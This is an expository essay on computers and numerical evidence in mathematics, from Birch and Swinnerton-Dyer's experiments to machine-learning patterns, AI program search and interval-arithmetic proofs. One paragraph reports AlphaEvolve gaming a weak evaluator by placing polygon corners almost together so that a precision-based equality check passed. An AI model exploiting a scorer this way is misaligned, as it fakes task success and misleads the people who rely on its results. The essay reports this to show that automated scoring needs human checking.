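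At Princeton, Birch had learned of theorems showing that, for some other kinds of equation, counting solutions modulo each prime gives information about solutions in ordinary numbers. He and Swinnerton-Dyer wondered whether something similar held for elliptic curves. Let Nₚ be the number of solutions modulo p, including the point at infinity. In the earlier example, y² = x³ + x + 1 with p = 5, Nₚ is 9 and Nₚ/p is 1.8. One might expect a curve with many rational points to have more solutions than usual modulo most primes. In autumn 1958 the two began multiplying the ratios Nₚ/p for all primes up to a limit P, to see whether the product grew faster for curves of higher rank.

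Birch, Coates and colleagues, in *Peter Swinnerton-Dyer (1927–2018)* (2019), describe what both men did in the work. The Cambridge computer laboratory gave them low priority, and on certain nights they could use the EDSAC computer from midnight until it broke down, usually a couple of hours later. They also had to compute the ranks, and EDSAC had so little fast memory that Swinnerton-Dyer was one of very few people who could have programmed it to do so.

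The product seemed to grow like C(log P)ʳ, where r is the rank and C depends on the curve. But it fluctuated so much that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could not guess a formula for C. Birch recalled that the correlation was "good enough to convince us", though they did not expect it to convince anyone else. A faster machine would have helped only a little, because they lacked theory. They turned to the L-function of a curve, L(E, s), which combines all the numbers Nₚ into a function of s. Formally, its value at s = 1 is the reciprocal of the infinite product they had been trying to estimate. For the curves y² = x³ − Dx, older mathematics gave an exact formula for that value.

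Swinnerton-Dyer calculated about sixty values. Birch plotted their logarithms against log D, and the points fell on parallel lines of slope −1/4. So each value was D^(−1/4) times a fixed constant and a power of 2, which they explained. This led to the main conjecture, that L(E, s) has a zero at s = 1 whose order is the rank. The order is the number of times the zero is repeated, so (s − 1)² has a zero of order 2 at s = 1. Their computations supported the conjecture for roughly 1,000 values of D.

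They also wanted an exact formula for L(E, 1) when it is not zero, which gave them a more demanding test. The formula involved the size of a group attached to the curve, the Tate–Shafarevich group. Ian Cassels had proved that this size, if finite, must be a perfect square. Their first formula sometimes implied a size that was not a square, and the error was always in the power of 2. Prodded by Cassels, they added factors for certain primes it had left out. The sizes then all came out as squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 or 81). The correction came from an existing theory rather than from fitting the formula to the data, and it has since held for far more curves than the original ones. By 2019 a public database held results for 2,247,187 elliptic curves, all consistent with the conjecture.

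The conjecture remains unproved in general. Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin proved that the order of the zero equals the rank when the order is 0 or 1. In the lecture excerpted in *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Formula*, Birch said that he and Swinnerton-Dyer could not even approach proofs of the relations they had found, "which must lie very deep". Researchers using machine learning later found patterns, now called murmurations, in the averages of the counts Nₚ.

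### Twelve trillion zeros

The Riemann hypothesis has more numerical evidence behind it than almost any other conjecture. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1, and which Bernhard Riemann extended to complex numbers s. The function's zeros determine how the primes deviate from their average distribution. The negative even integers are zeros for a simple reason, and the hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The first of these is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

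A computer can rigorously check the Riemann hypothesis up to a given height T. On the line where the real part is 1/2, a suitable multiple of the zeta function takes only real values, so each change of sign reveals a zero. The computer counts these changes up to T. Alan Turing devised a practical way to find the total number of zeros up to T, on or off the line. If the two counts agree, no zero below T is off the line.

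Jørgen Gram had located 15 zeros of the Riemann zeta function by hand by 1903, and Turing used an early computer to check about 1,100 in 1950. Jan van de Lune, Herman te Riele and Dik Winter reached 1.5 billion in the 1980s. In 2021 David Platt and Timothy Trudgian published a check to height 3 × 10¹², which covers about 12.4 trillion zeros. The proof of November 2026 settled the infinitely many remaining cases.

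Some experts had not found this sort of evidence persuasive. Borwein (2008), in *Implications of Experimental Mathematics for the Philosophy of Mathematics*, reported that some still thought the hypothesis might be false and that the billions of known zeros were much too small to be representative. The irregularities in the positions of the zeros at height T typically grow like the square root of log log T. When T is 3 × 10¹², log log T is only about 3.4, so even a check of trillions of zeros would find hardly any large irregularities. The sceptics were wrong about the hypothesis, but they distrusted the evidence because of their experience with similar problems.

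### Conjectures that failed far out

One of these problems was about counting primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss proposed an estimate, now written li(x), for the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000 the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The estimate is too high in every case anyone has computed, and Jan Büthe has confirmed this for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. Yannick Saouter and Patrick Demichel showed in 2010 that the first switch comes no later than a little over 10³¹⁶. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ numbers a second would need about 10²⁹⁸ seconds to count that far, so only a theoretical argument could have revealed the failure.

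The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total that starts at 0 and goes through the whole numbers, adding 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and subtracting 1 for each with an odd number, but skipping any number with a repeated prime factor. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had a table up to 10,000, conjectured that for every n > 1 the total after n numbers lies between −√n and √n. A proof would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture. The total divided by √n behaves like a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeta zeros, and it becomes large only where many waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits, then used LLL, an algorithm that can also search for integer relations, to find a place where many waves nearly coincide. They showed that the ratio somewhere exceeds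 1.06 and elsewhere falls below −1.009, but they didn't identify a particular n where either happens. Greg Hurst later checked every n up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception.

Pólya's conjecture failed much earlier. C. B. Haselgrove proved it false in 1958, R. Sherman Lehman found a specific counterexample in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one, 906,150,257, in 1980. Pólya had checked 1,500 cases, about one six-hundred-thousandth of the way to that number. A modern computer could find this counterexample quickly, so here a lack of computing power did leave mathematicians with a false belief for longer than necessary.

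But mathematicians already had theoretical reasons for doubt. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that if either Pólya's or Mertens's conjecture were true, the heights of the zeta zeros would satisfy infinitely many integer relations, and nobody knew of even one. All three failures involve totals governed by these zeros, so they are closer to one warning about numerical evidence than to three independent ones. They are also famous because they are surprising, and nobody appears to have counted how often conjectures with this much support turn out to be true.

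### Do checked cases support a general claim?

Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that numbers are a poor subject for generalising from examples, because a number's position in the sequence affects its properties. Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, developed this into a more radical argument. Baker argued that people can check a claim only for numbers that are small compared with almost all others, so any sample is biased, because size affects how numbers behave. The sample is also an infinitesimal part of the whole. Baker concluded that checked cases alone should add nothing to confidence in a claim about every whole number.

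He allowed that mathematicians might have particular reasons to trust the cases for particular conjectures. Paseau's *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (2023) develops this point with Goldbach's conjecture. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes fluctuates but tends to grow. In the computed range, every even number from 100,000 upwards can be written in at least 500 ways. A simple estimate from the density of primes also suggests that the number of ways keeps growing. A counterexample would have none, so it would most likely be a small number, in the range already checked. By contrast, consider odd perfect numbers. A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Searching the first trillion odd numbers without finding one tells us very little, because Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved in 2012 that any odd perfect number must be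 larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

Paseau also has an argument that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose that each additional case strengthens the evidence a little, and that this strength is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. As one checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, the strength keeps rising but cannot pass 1, so it approaches some limit. The cases up to some number N therefore provide almost all the support that checking could ever provide, which means that most of the support must come from small cases.

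This argument works against someone who thinks that small cases count for less than large ones, but not against Baker's 2007 position, because he denied that the cases add anything. It also does not show how large N is. For Gauss's estimate of the number of primes, a sensible N might be larger than 10³¹⁶. Paseau holds that the argument affects only some kinds of scepticism about size.

Baker still thinks that small numbers are unrepresentative, but in his 2024 paper he now argues that this makes them a harder test. The numbers up to 1,000 include many primes, squares and Fibonacci numbers, as well as unusual combinations of these properties, such as 0, 1 and 144, the only squares in the Fibonacci sequence. They also include most boundary cases, such as 2, which would be a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture did not exclude it. Baker compares this to testing a supposed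 limit on human strength by measuring professional athletes, who are unrepresentative in a way that makes the test harder.

This seems right for conjectures that would fail because some individual number has a peculiar property. It is much less convincing for Pólya's conjecture, which opens Baker's paper. That conjecture fails at 906,150,257 because of a total accumulated over all the numbers before it, not because the number itself is especially peculiar. Small numbers don't severely test how such totals behave at much larger numbers. Whether checked cases deserve much weight therefore depends on how a counterexample could arise, and people usually need some theory to judge that.

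Evidence that a conjecture is true need not be evidence that it can be proved. In *Provability and numerical experiments*, Pruss (2018) argues that computer checks of Goldbach's conjecture seem to support its truth without significantly supporting the claim that it has a proof.

### Should mathematicians accept results without proof?

Jonathan Borwein thought mathematicians should sometimes rely on numerical evidence. He wrote that it was now both necessary and possible to admit inductive methods fully into mathematical argument. He cited Kurt Gödel, who in 1951 saw no reason to exclude such methods if mathematics describes an objective world. Borwein asked readers to imagine an identity buried in a long paper on an unfamiliar subject, and whether they would trust it more after staring at the proof or after confirming it to 10,000 decimal places. His example was an identity from quantum field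 theory that a computer had verified to 20,000 digits in 45 minutes on 1,024 processors, although nobody had any idea how to prove it.

Many mathematicians would probably choose the digits. But an identity between two constants is a single claim, and more digits test it more severely. A conjecture about all whole numbers always has infinitely many cases left to check, so Borwein's example does little to justify relying on numerical evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. Bailey and Borwein (2015), in *Exploratory Experimentation and Computation*, are more cautious, writing that there is still as much need to establish the proper role of proof.

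Doron Zeilberger went further in *Theorems for a Price* (1993). He expected that certainty would often become too expensive, and that mathematicians would settle for strong evidence and state what a full proof would cost. He imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and that $10 billion could settle it completely. The proposal is reasonable for some families of identities, because a known algorithm would produce a proof if someone paid to run it. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for Goldbach's conjecture, and it is unclear how to calculate the probability.

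Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published the best-known warning against results without proof in the same year, in *"Theoretical Mathematics"*. Their main target was speculative work influenced by theoretical physics, but the argument also applies to numerical evidence. If the person who announces a result gets the credit, others have little reason to do the hard work of proving it, and later researchers cannot tell which results in the literature are reliable. Jaffe and Quinn would allow speculation, but they wanted authors to label it clearly and the community to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof.

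The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture suggests that this arrangement can work. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer presented it as a conjecture and it kept their names, but Gross, Zagier and Kolyvagin still became famous for proving part of it. A less celebrated conjecture might not attract such mathematicians. Numerical evidence can also save mathematicians time by showing them where to direct their efforts. Lennart Carleson spent years looking for a counterexample to a 1913 conjecture about Fourier series before he decided that none could exist. He then took two or three years to prove the conjecture, using techniques that were mostly less than twenty years old, and said that being convinced of what the true result was had mattered most.

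## Machine learning on mathematical databases and automated searches for examples

Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had to compute their own data, but number theorists today can often use databases of millions of examples that other people have already computed. They can search these databases for patterns that nobody was looking for when the examples were computed.

### Tables of numbers, curves and knots

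The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) grew out of a 2007 workshop. In June 2026 it held 24 million L-functions, 21 million fields (number systems that allow division), 7.5 million curves and other geometric objects, and 850,000 modular forms, according to Roe's *LMFDB* (2026). More than 100 mathematicians had contributed to it by 2021 (Cremona, Jones and colleagues, *The L-Functions and Modular Forms Database*, 2021).

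According to the LMFDB, John Cremona computed the core of its elliptic curve data, a complete list of curves with conductor up to 500,000. The conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. Cremona's method finds the relevant modular forms by linear algebra and constructs curves from them. The list is complete only because every elliptic curve is modular, a theorem that grew out of Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Computing classical modular forms* (2020) reports that the calculations behind the LMFDB's modular forms data took over 100 years of processor time, and describes comparing the output of different methods to catch errors. Roe argues that stored calculations of this length stay valuable now that AI models can write code, because a program written by a model still takes time to run.

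Someone who has calculated 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 can type the numbers into the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and learn that they are the Catalan numbers, which count, among many other things, the ways to bracket a product. Neil Sloane started the collection as a graduate student in 1964, and it now has more than 370,000 sequences. Volunteers submit most of them, and a guess on an old OEIS community page puts the number of contributors at ten thousand.

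A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Peter Guthrie Tait and Charles Little made tables of knots by hand in the nineteenth century, sorting them by the fewest crossings needed to draw them. In the 1970s Kenneth Perko, a lawyer, discovered that their tables listed one ten-crossing knot twice. In 1998 Jim Hoste, Morwen Thistlethwaite and Jeff Weeks published a computer-made table of all 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings. Benjamin Burton extended the list to 19 crossings in 2020, bringing the total to about 352 million.

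### The signature of a knot

In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used knot tables to look for a connection between two branches of knot theory. Both study invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the knot. One branch has algebraic invariants such as the signature, a whole number that one can calculate from a drawing of the knot. The other studies the space around the knot, which for most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry whose volume and lengths are invariants. The mathematicians on the project, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford, suspected that the two kinds of invariant were related but didn't know how.

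The researchers took the knots with up to 16 crossings and added random knots with up to 80. They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time on knots outside its training data, against about 25% for guessing. This suggested that a relationship existed but didn't show what it was. To find it, the researchers measured how sensitive the predictions were to each input, a technique called attribution. Three inputs mattered far more than the rest, and a network trained on these three alone was about as accurate.

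All three describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. They are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which records the short way round the tube, and a number λ, which records the long way. Juhász and Lackenby combined them into a single quantity, the real part of λ/μ, and called it the slope. To picture it, start on a short loop around the tube and walk along the surface at right angles to the loop until you meet it again. The slope measures how far around the loop you have drifted. The data suggested that the slope is roughly twice the signature σ, and the mathematicians conjectured that for some constants c₁ and c₂ every hyperbolic knot satisfies

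|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

This agreed with several large datasets, but it is false. Juhász and Lackenby constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. They then proved a corrected version, in which r is the injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest closed path that cannot be tightened any further:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³.

Knots whose strands twist around each other very many times can have a tiny r, which makes the right-hand side large and allows the first conjecture to fail. The mathematicians found this problem by thinking about how the conjecture might be wrong. More data of the same kind would probably not have revealed it, because such knots are rare both in the tables and among random knots.

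The networks needed only a few hours on a single graphics processor. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in a review that deep learning played a small part in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. That seems plausible, since the relationship was close to a straight line. The study's other result, on symmetric groups, relied more on the network. Ju and Dong point out that this approach requires a question for which large, representative datasets exist, and people who understand both machine learning and the mathematics. The second requirement was probably harder to meet here.

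### Murmurations

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained simple classifiers on elliptic curves from the LMFDB. They described each curve E by a list of numbers

aₚ(E) = p + 1 − Nₚ,

one for each prime p, where Nₚ is the number of solutions modulo p, as before. (For y² = x³ + x + 1, a₅ is 5 + 1 − 9 = −3.) From this list alone a classifier could tell curves of different rank apart with high accuracy. That was not very surprising, because the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture implies that the numbers Nₚ determine the rank. But it was unclear what the classifiers were using.

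In 2022 Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, looked into this with the other three. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of inputs that vary most across a dataset, and the results led them to plot a simple average. For each prime p, they averaged aₚ over all curves of rank 0 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, then did the same for rank 1. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, so the rank 1 average should be lower. It is lower for small primes, but as p grows the two averages oscillate around zero in slow waves, each roughly the mirror image of the other. The shape reminded the researchers of flocks of starlings, hence the name murmurations, and Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve 'Murmurations' Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) brought it to a wider audience.

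Andrew Sutherland at MIT repeated the plot with far more curves and found that the waves keep their shape when plotted against p divided by the conductor. Number theorists usually fix one curve and let p grow, and then the values of aₚ look like noise. The waves appear only when one fixes p and averages over many curves of similar conductor, which helps to explain why nobody had seen them before. Cremona's tables had contained the necessary data for well over a decade, and the average takes little computing, so anyone who plotted it could have found the waves years earlier.

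Mathematicians soon found proofs for related objects. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina, a doctoral student at Princeton, proved that modular forms of the relevant kind have murmurations and gave an exact formula for the waves. Elliptic curves correspond to only a small share of these forms, so her theorem does not prove the pattern originally observed. Will Sawin and Sutherland came closer to a proof in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025). They proved a theorem about a smoothed average over elliptic curves, used it to conjecture a formula for the waves, and found that the formula agreed well with the data.

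In the later paper *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues use neural networks that also predict rank accurately from the aₚ. They find that how murmurations and the older Mestre–Nagao sums contribute to the predictions varies with the conductor.

### Why the small cases can mislead

These tables all start with the simplest objects and stop where the computation became impractical, so a model trained on them learns only from relatively simple ones. Elliptic curves show how this can mislead. Mathematicians conjecture that half of all curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, with higher ranks making up a vanishing share, so that the average rank is 1/2. In tables from the 2000s, the average was well above 1/2 and still rising as the conductor grew, and a sizeable minority of curves had rank 2. Someone who trusted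 that trend would have rejected the conjecture. In 2016, Jennifer Balakrishnan and colleagues ordered a much larger set of more than 200 million curves by the size of their coefficients and saw the average start to fall.

A proof that covers all cases removes this worry, as it did for the corrected inequality for knots. Without a proof, a researcher can test the pattern on examples from a different source, but the first knot conjecture passed such a test and still had to be corrected.

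### Searching for programs

Databases are of little use for finding an object that nobody has ever built, so researchers have used language models to write programs that build candidates. FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, works on problems where a computer can score any proposed answer. A person writes the scoring program, called the evaluator, and a basic program that produces an answer. The language model receives a few of the best programs from a pool and writes a new one. The evaluator runs it and scores what it builds, the better programs go back into the pool, and the cycle repeats, typically about a million times. The method can work even when most of the model's programs fail, because the evaluator discards them.

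The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In the card game SET, the 81 cards correspond to points with four coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and a winning trio is three points in a line. The largest cap set in the game has 20 cards. With eight coordinates, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch produced a program that builds one with 512. Because the output was a program rather than a list of points, people could see how the set was built. On a related problem, they noticed that the code treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and they got an even better result by restricting the search to symmetric solutions.

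AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses stronger models and rewrites whole files of code. It raised the record for how many equal balls can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported running it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. One of the problems where it fell short was designing weights for counting primes, which depends on structure in number theory that it failed to exploit even with expert hints.

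AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding faults in the evaluators. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. People had to notice this and rewrite the evaluator, so even automatic scoring needs somebody to check that it measures the right thing.

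One of AlphaEvolve's records was beaten within weeks. It concerned how many more differences than sums two finite sets of whole numbers can have, measured by an exponent. AlphaEvolve raised the best exponent from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of about 54,000 numbers. Robert Gerbicz then reached 1.17305 by explicitly constructing a set with more than 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ elements. A search that has to list a set's elements could not find one that large, although a program that reasoned about a general formula might.

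Ju and Dong, writing in May 2026, list several open-source systems modelled on AlphaEvolve and conclude that this kind of search is still limited to problems with a well-defined score. It doesn't produce the concepts that connect different areas. But a single example can settle a famous question. The inverse Galois problem asks whether every finite group is the symmetry group of the roots of some polynomial with rational coefficients. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had found polynomials for all of the 26 exceptional simple groups except M₂₃. In May 2026, six mathematicians who had never worked together began working on M₂₃ at a workshop. They used AI to sift through combinations of the group's symmetries and settled the case within three months, as Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*.

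### Elliptic curves of record rank

Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large, so people search for curves of high rank. The record stood for eighteen years, then rose four times in just over two years.

| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | May 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
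| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The table gives each rank as "at least" some number because anyone can prove a lower bound by listing enough independent points, which a computer can easily check. Proving that there are no more independent points is much harder. Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, note that determining the exact ranks depends on unproved conjectures.

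High-rank curves are so rare that testing curves at random is very unlikely to find one. Elkies starts from a family of curves with many known rational points. For example, the curve y² = x³ + tx + 1 contains the point (0, 1) for every t, so almost every fraction t gives a curve of rank at least 1. Elkies found a family that forms a type of surface called K3 and has 17 independent points given by formulas in t. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17, I*, explains that 17 is the most that such a surface can have. The search then only has to find values of t for which the curve has extra independent points. At t = −2/377 there are at least 8 extra, and at t = −9529/5471 there are at least 11, which gave the record of 28.

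Looking for extra points is slow, so searchers first apply a quick test due to Jean-François Mestre and Koh-ichi Nagao, which Elkies and Klagsbrun call the core ingredient in their searches. For each curve, the test adds up a quantity based on the number of solutions modulo many primes, and searchers keep only the curves with unusually high totals. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer started from the same reasoning in 1958.

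In June 2026 David Renshaw, of an institute for computer-assisted mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, set up a public leaderboard. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell, who both knew the field well, then got their two curves from an unreleased version of Claude with a relatively simple prompt. The conductor of the first curve, which the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* gives in full, has 148 digits, while Cremona's complete list stops at six-digit conductors, so nobody could have found such a curve by looking through the database.

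Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on AI and mathematics. By 19 November 2026 they knew of three curves of rank at least 32. One machine searching a billion curves a second would need over 300 years to search that many, so computing clearly mattered. But all the new curves come from the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, the column reports, and Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb, who keeps a list of rank records, stresses that a human constructed the geometric object behind them.

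This is mostly right, but the summer's progress involved at least some new mathematics as well as a larger search. Elkies wrote on 25 August that the curves of rank 30 and 31 do not belong to his family, and that Alpöge and Howell had not yet revealed their method. They may have applied the technique to a different surface. For years Elkies's surface was the only one known to be useful for this, but from August onwards Li found several others that are similarly rich.

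It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from AI. Elkies announced his surface in 2006 without publishing its equation, whose coefficients run to about 800 digits. He expected others to reconstruct it, but to his surprise nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein succeeded with help from the AI models Claude and Grok. For twenty years, then, most people who might have joined the search lacked the equation, which they needed most. The leaderboard probably attracted people too. Nobody ran a fair test, which would have given searchers without AI the same equation and computers.

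The research group Epoch AI had included finding a curve of rank 30 in its list of open problems for AI. In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, it said it hoped an AI would solve the problem through a useful new idea. Lewis Combes, one of the three people at the University of Sydney who found another of the rank 32 curves, told Quanta that after the August announcements he half-expected a new record every week, from some unpublished method for producing ever higher ranks. None came, and he sees no hint that anyone has such a method. More records of this kind would not show whether ranks have a limit. *On the infinitude of elliptic curves over a number field with prescribed small rank* (2026) cites a heuristic argument predicting that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. If it is correct, all the curves in the table belong to a finite list, and searches could keep finding more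 curves on that list for a long time without anyone knowing how many are left.

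## Computer proofs about differential equations

A computer can check the rational points on an elliptic curve exactly. Differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change, are harder. Their solutions are functions that usually have no exact formula, so computers can only approximate them. Engineers routinely rely on these approximations, but the approximations don't prove anything by themselves.

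### From rounded numbers to guaranteed bounds

One source of error is rounding. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer that works out (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gets 0. Another is that the computer replaces continuous time with small steps. Take the equation y′ = y², starting from y = 1 at time 0. Its exact solution, 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite at t = 1, which mathematicians call blow-up, or a singularity. With steps of 0.1, the simplest numerical method adds 0.1 × y² to y each time. It gives about 6.13 at t = 1 and then continues with larger finite numbers, missing the singularity. The opposite error also occurs. The solution of y′ = −100y decays to zero, but the same method multiplies y by −9 at every step, so the computed values grow in size without limit.

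Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. If x lies between 1.414 and 1.415, then x² lies between 1.999396 and 2.002225. After every operation the computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding cannot push the true value outside. A program can also put an interval around the error from each time step, using a formula for the largest possible error. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster describes this as turning numerical evidence into "rigorous mathematical fact" in the abstract of a July talk, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mathstodon.

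However, the intervals tend to widen. If x is somewhere between 0 and 1, the rule for subtraction puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. A long calculation can end with a bound that is true but too wide to be useful. Much of the work in these proofs, including Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, therefore goes into arranging the calculation to keep the bounds tight.

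### Proving that a true solution is nearby

The standard method starts from an approximate solution, found by any means at all, and proves that an exact one lies close to it. The equation x² = 2 shows how. Let f(x) = x² − 2, take 1.414 as the guess, and define

T(x) = x − f(x)/(2 × 1.414).

If T leaves a number unchanged, that number is called a fixed point and f is zero there, so the task is to find one. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, T has exactly one fixed point in an interval if it maps the interval into itself and multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some constant less than 1.

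Since f(1.414) = −0.000604, T moves the guess by 0.000604/2.828, or about 0.00021. Now consider all the numbers within a distance r of the guess. There the slope of T, which is 1 − x/1.414, is at most r/1.414 in size, so T(x) differs from T(1.414) by at most r²/1.414. T therefore maps the interval into itself if

0.00021 + r²/1.414 < r.

At r = 0.0003 the second term is about 0.00000006, so the inequality holds. The slope is also far below 1, so Banach's theorem gives exactly one root within 0.0003 of 1.414. The true distance is about 0.000214. From the guess 1, the same test would require 0.5 + r² < r, which is false for every r. The test can therefore fail even when a root exists, so only a passed test is conclusive.

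When the unknown is a function, the steps are the same but each is harder. The guess might be a sum of thousands of waves or a function pieced together from polynomials. Putting it into the equation leaves an error, called the residual, which the computer has to bound everywhere, including between its grid points. Dividing by 2 × 1.414 becomes solving a linear differential equation, and somebody has to prove how much this step can magnify an error of any shape. A computer can test only finitely many shapes, so a person has to handle the infinitely many others by analysis. There are also many ways to measure the distance between two functions, and the inequality may hold for one and fail for another.

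### Tucker and the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a highly simplified model of convection:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

On a computer, the solutions wind around two loops in an irregular order and trace out a shape like a butterfly's wings. Solutions that start very close together soon separate. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so a computed path soon has little to do with the true path from the same starting point. No one could prove that the true motion didn't settle into a very long repeating cycle. In the 1970s mathematicians devised a geometric model that was provably chaotic and looked just like Lorenz's picture. Whether his equations actually behave like the model became the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

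Warwick Tucker solved it in *The Lorenz attractor exists* (1999). Paths repeatedly cross the plane z = 27, so Tucker covered the relevant part of that plane with small rectangles. For each rectangle, an interval program computed a region certain to contain the points where paths starting there next returned to the plane. The computation had to show that the paths return inside the covered area, and that nearby points separate fast enough in certain directions to rule out a stable cycle. The program only had to follow each rectangle for one trip, so errors had little time to grow. Because both conditions are strict inequalities, the result still holds if the numbers 10, 28 and 8/3 change slightly.

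The program could not handle paths that pass close to the origin, because the motion stops at the origin and a trip passing near it can take arbitrarily long. Tucker found a change of coordinates that makes the equations almost linear there, and proved explicit bounds on how far they are from linear. Whenever a rectangle entered a small cube around the origin, the program used the resulting formulas to find where it came out. Lorenz made the discovery by experiment, the interval program computed the bounds for most of each trip, and mathematicians developed the geometric model and the treatment of the origin by analysis.

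### Chen and Hou's blow-up at a wall

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. In 2013 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou found strong numerical signs that a smooth flow can blow up, and they presented them at length in *Toward the Finite Time Blowup of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations*. They simulated fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves rotate in opposite directions. In a ring halfway up the wall, the vorticity (the local rate of spin) grew about 300-million-fold before the simulation stopped. The growth looked convincing, but finite growth in a simulation, however large, does not prove that the true vorticity becomes infinite.

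Jiajie Chen and Hou turned this into a proof in two papers of 2022 and 2023, one on the analysis and one on the rigorous numerics. They had developed the approach with De Huang on simpler equations. They first zoomed in on the singularity as it forms. In the example y′ = y², multiplying y by the remaining time, 1 − t, gives the constant 1, so the blow-up becomes stationary. In the same way, a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up looks stationary in suitably rescaled variables. Chen and Hou computed an approximate stationary profile, then proved that any flow starting close enough to it stays close for all rescaled time. Infinite rescaled time corresponds to a finite ordinary time, so the real flow blows up. An approximate profile was enough because they could prove that the equations damp small disturbances strongly enough to outweigh the residual and the nonlinear effects.

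Humans did most of the work of proving the damping. The velocity at one point depends on the vorticity everywhere, so a disturbance in one place affects the flow everywhere else. Chen and Hou designed a measure of distance that weights regions differently, and used optimal transport, the theory of moving mass as efficiently as possible, to get sharp inequalities for the velocity. They then split off a part of the problem involving only finitely many directions and controlled it with computed solutions. Interval arithmetic bounded the residual, the errors in those solutions and the constants in the inequalities.

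The theorem covers smooth flows of finite energy in a cylinder, and *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) points out that this setting includes a solid wall. Charles Fefferman of Princeton explains in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the wall matters because the singularity may arise from the fluid's interaction with it.

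### Searching for unstable singularities

Luo and Hou could see their singularity in a simulation because it is stable, meaning that a slightly different starting flow also blows up. Many researchers expect any singularity in a fluid without a wall to be unstable. Such a singularity would be very hard to simulate, because the smallest rounding error would push the flow away from it.

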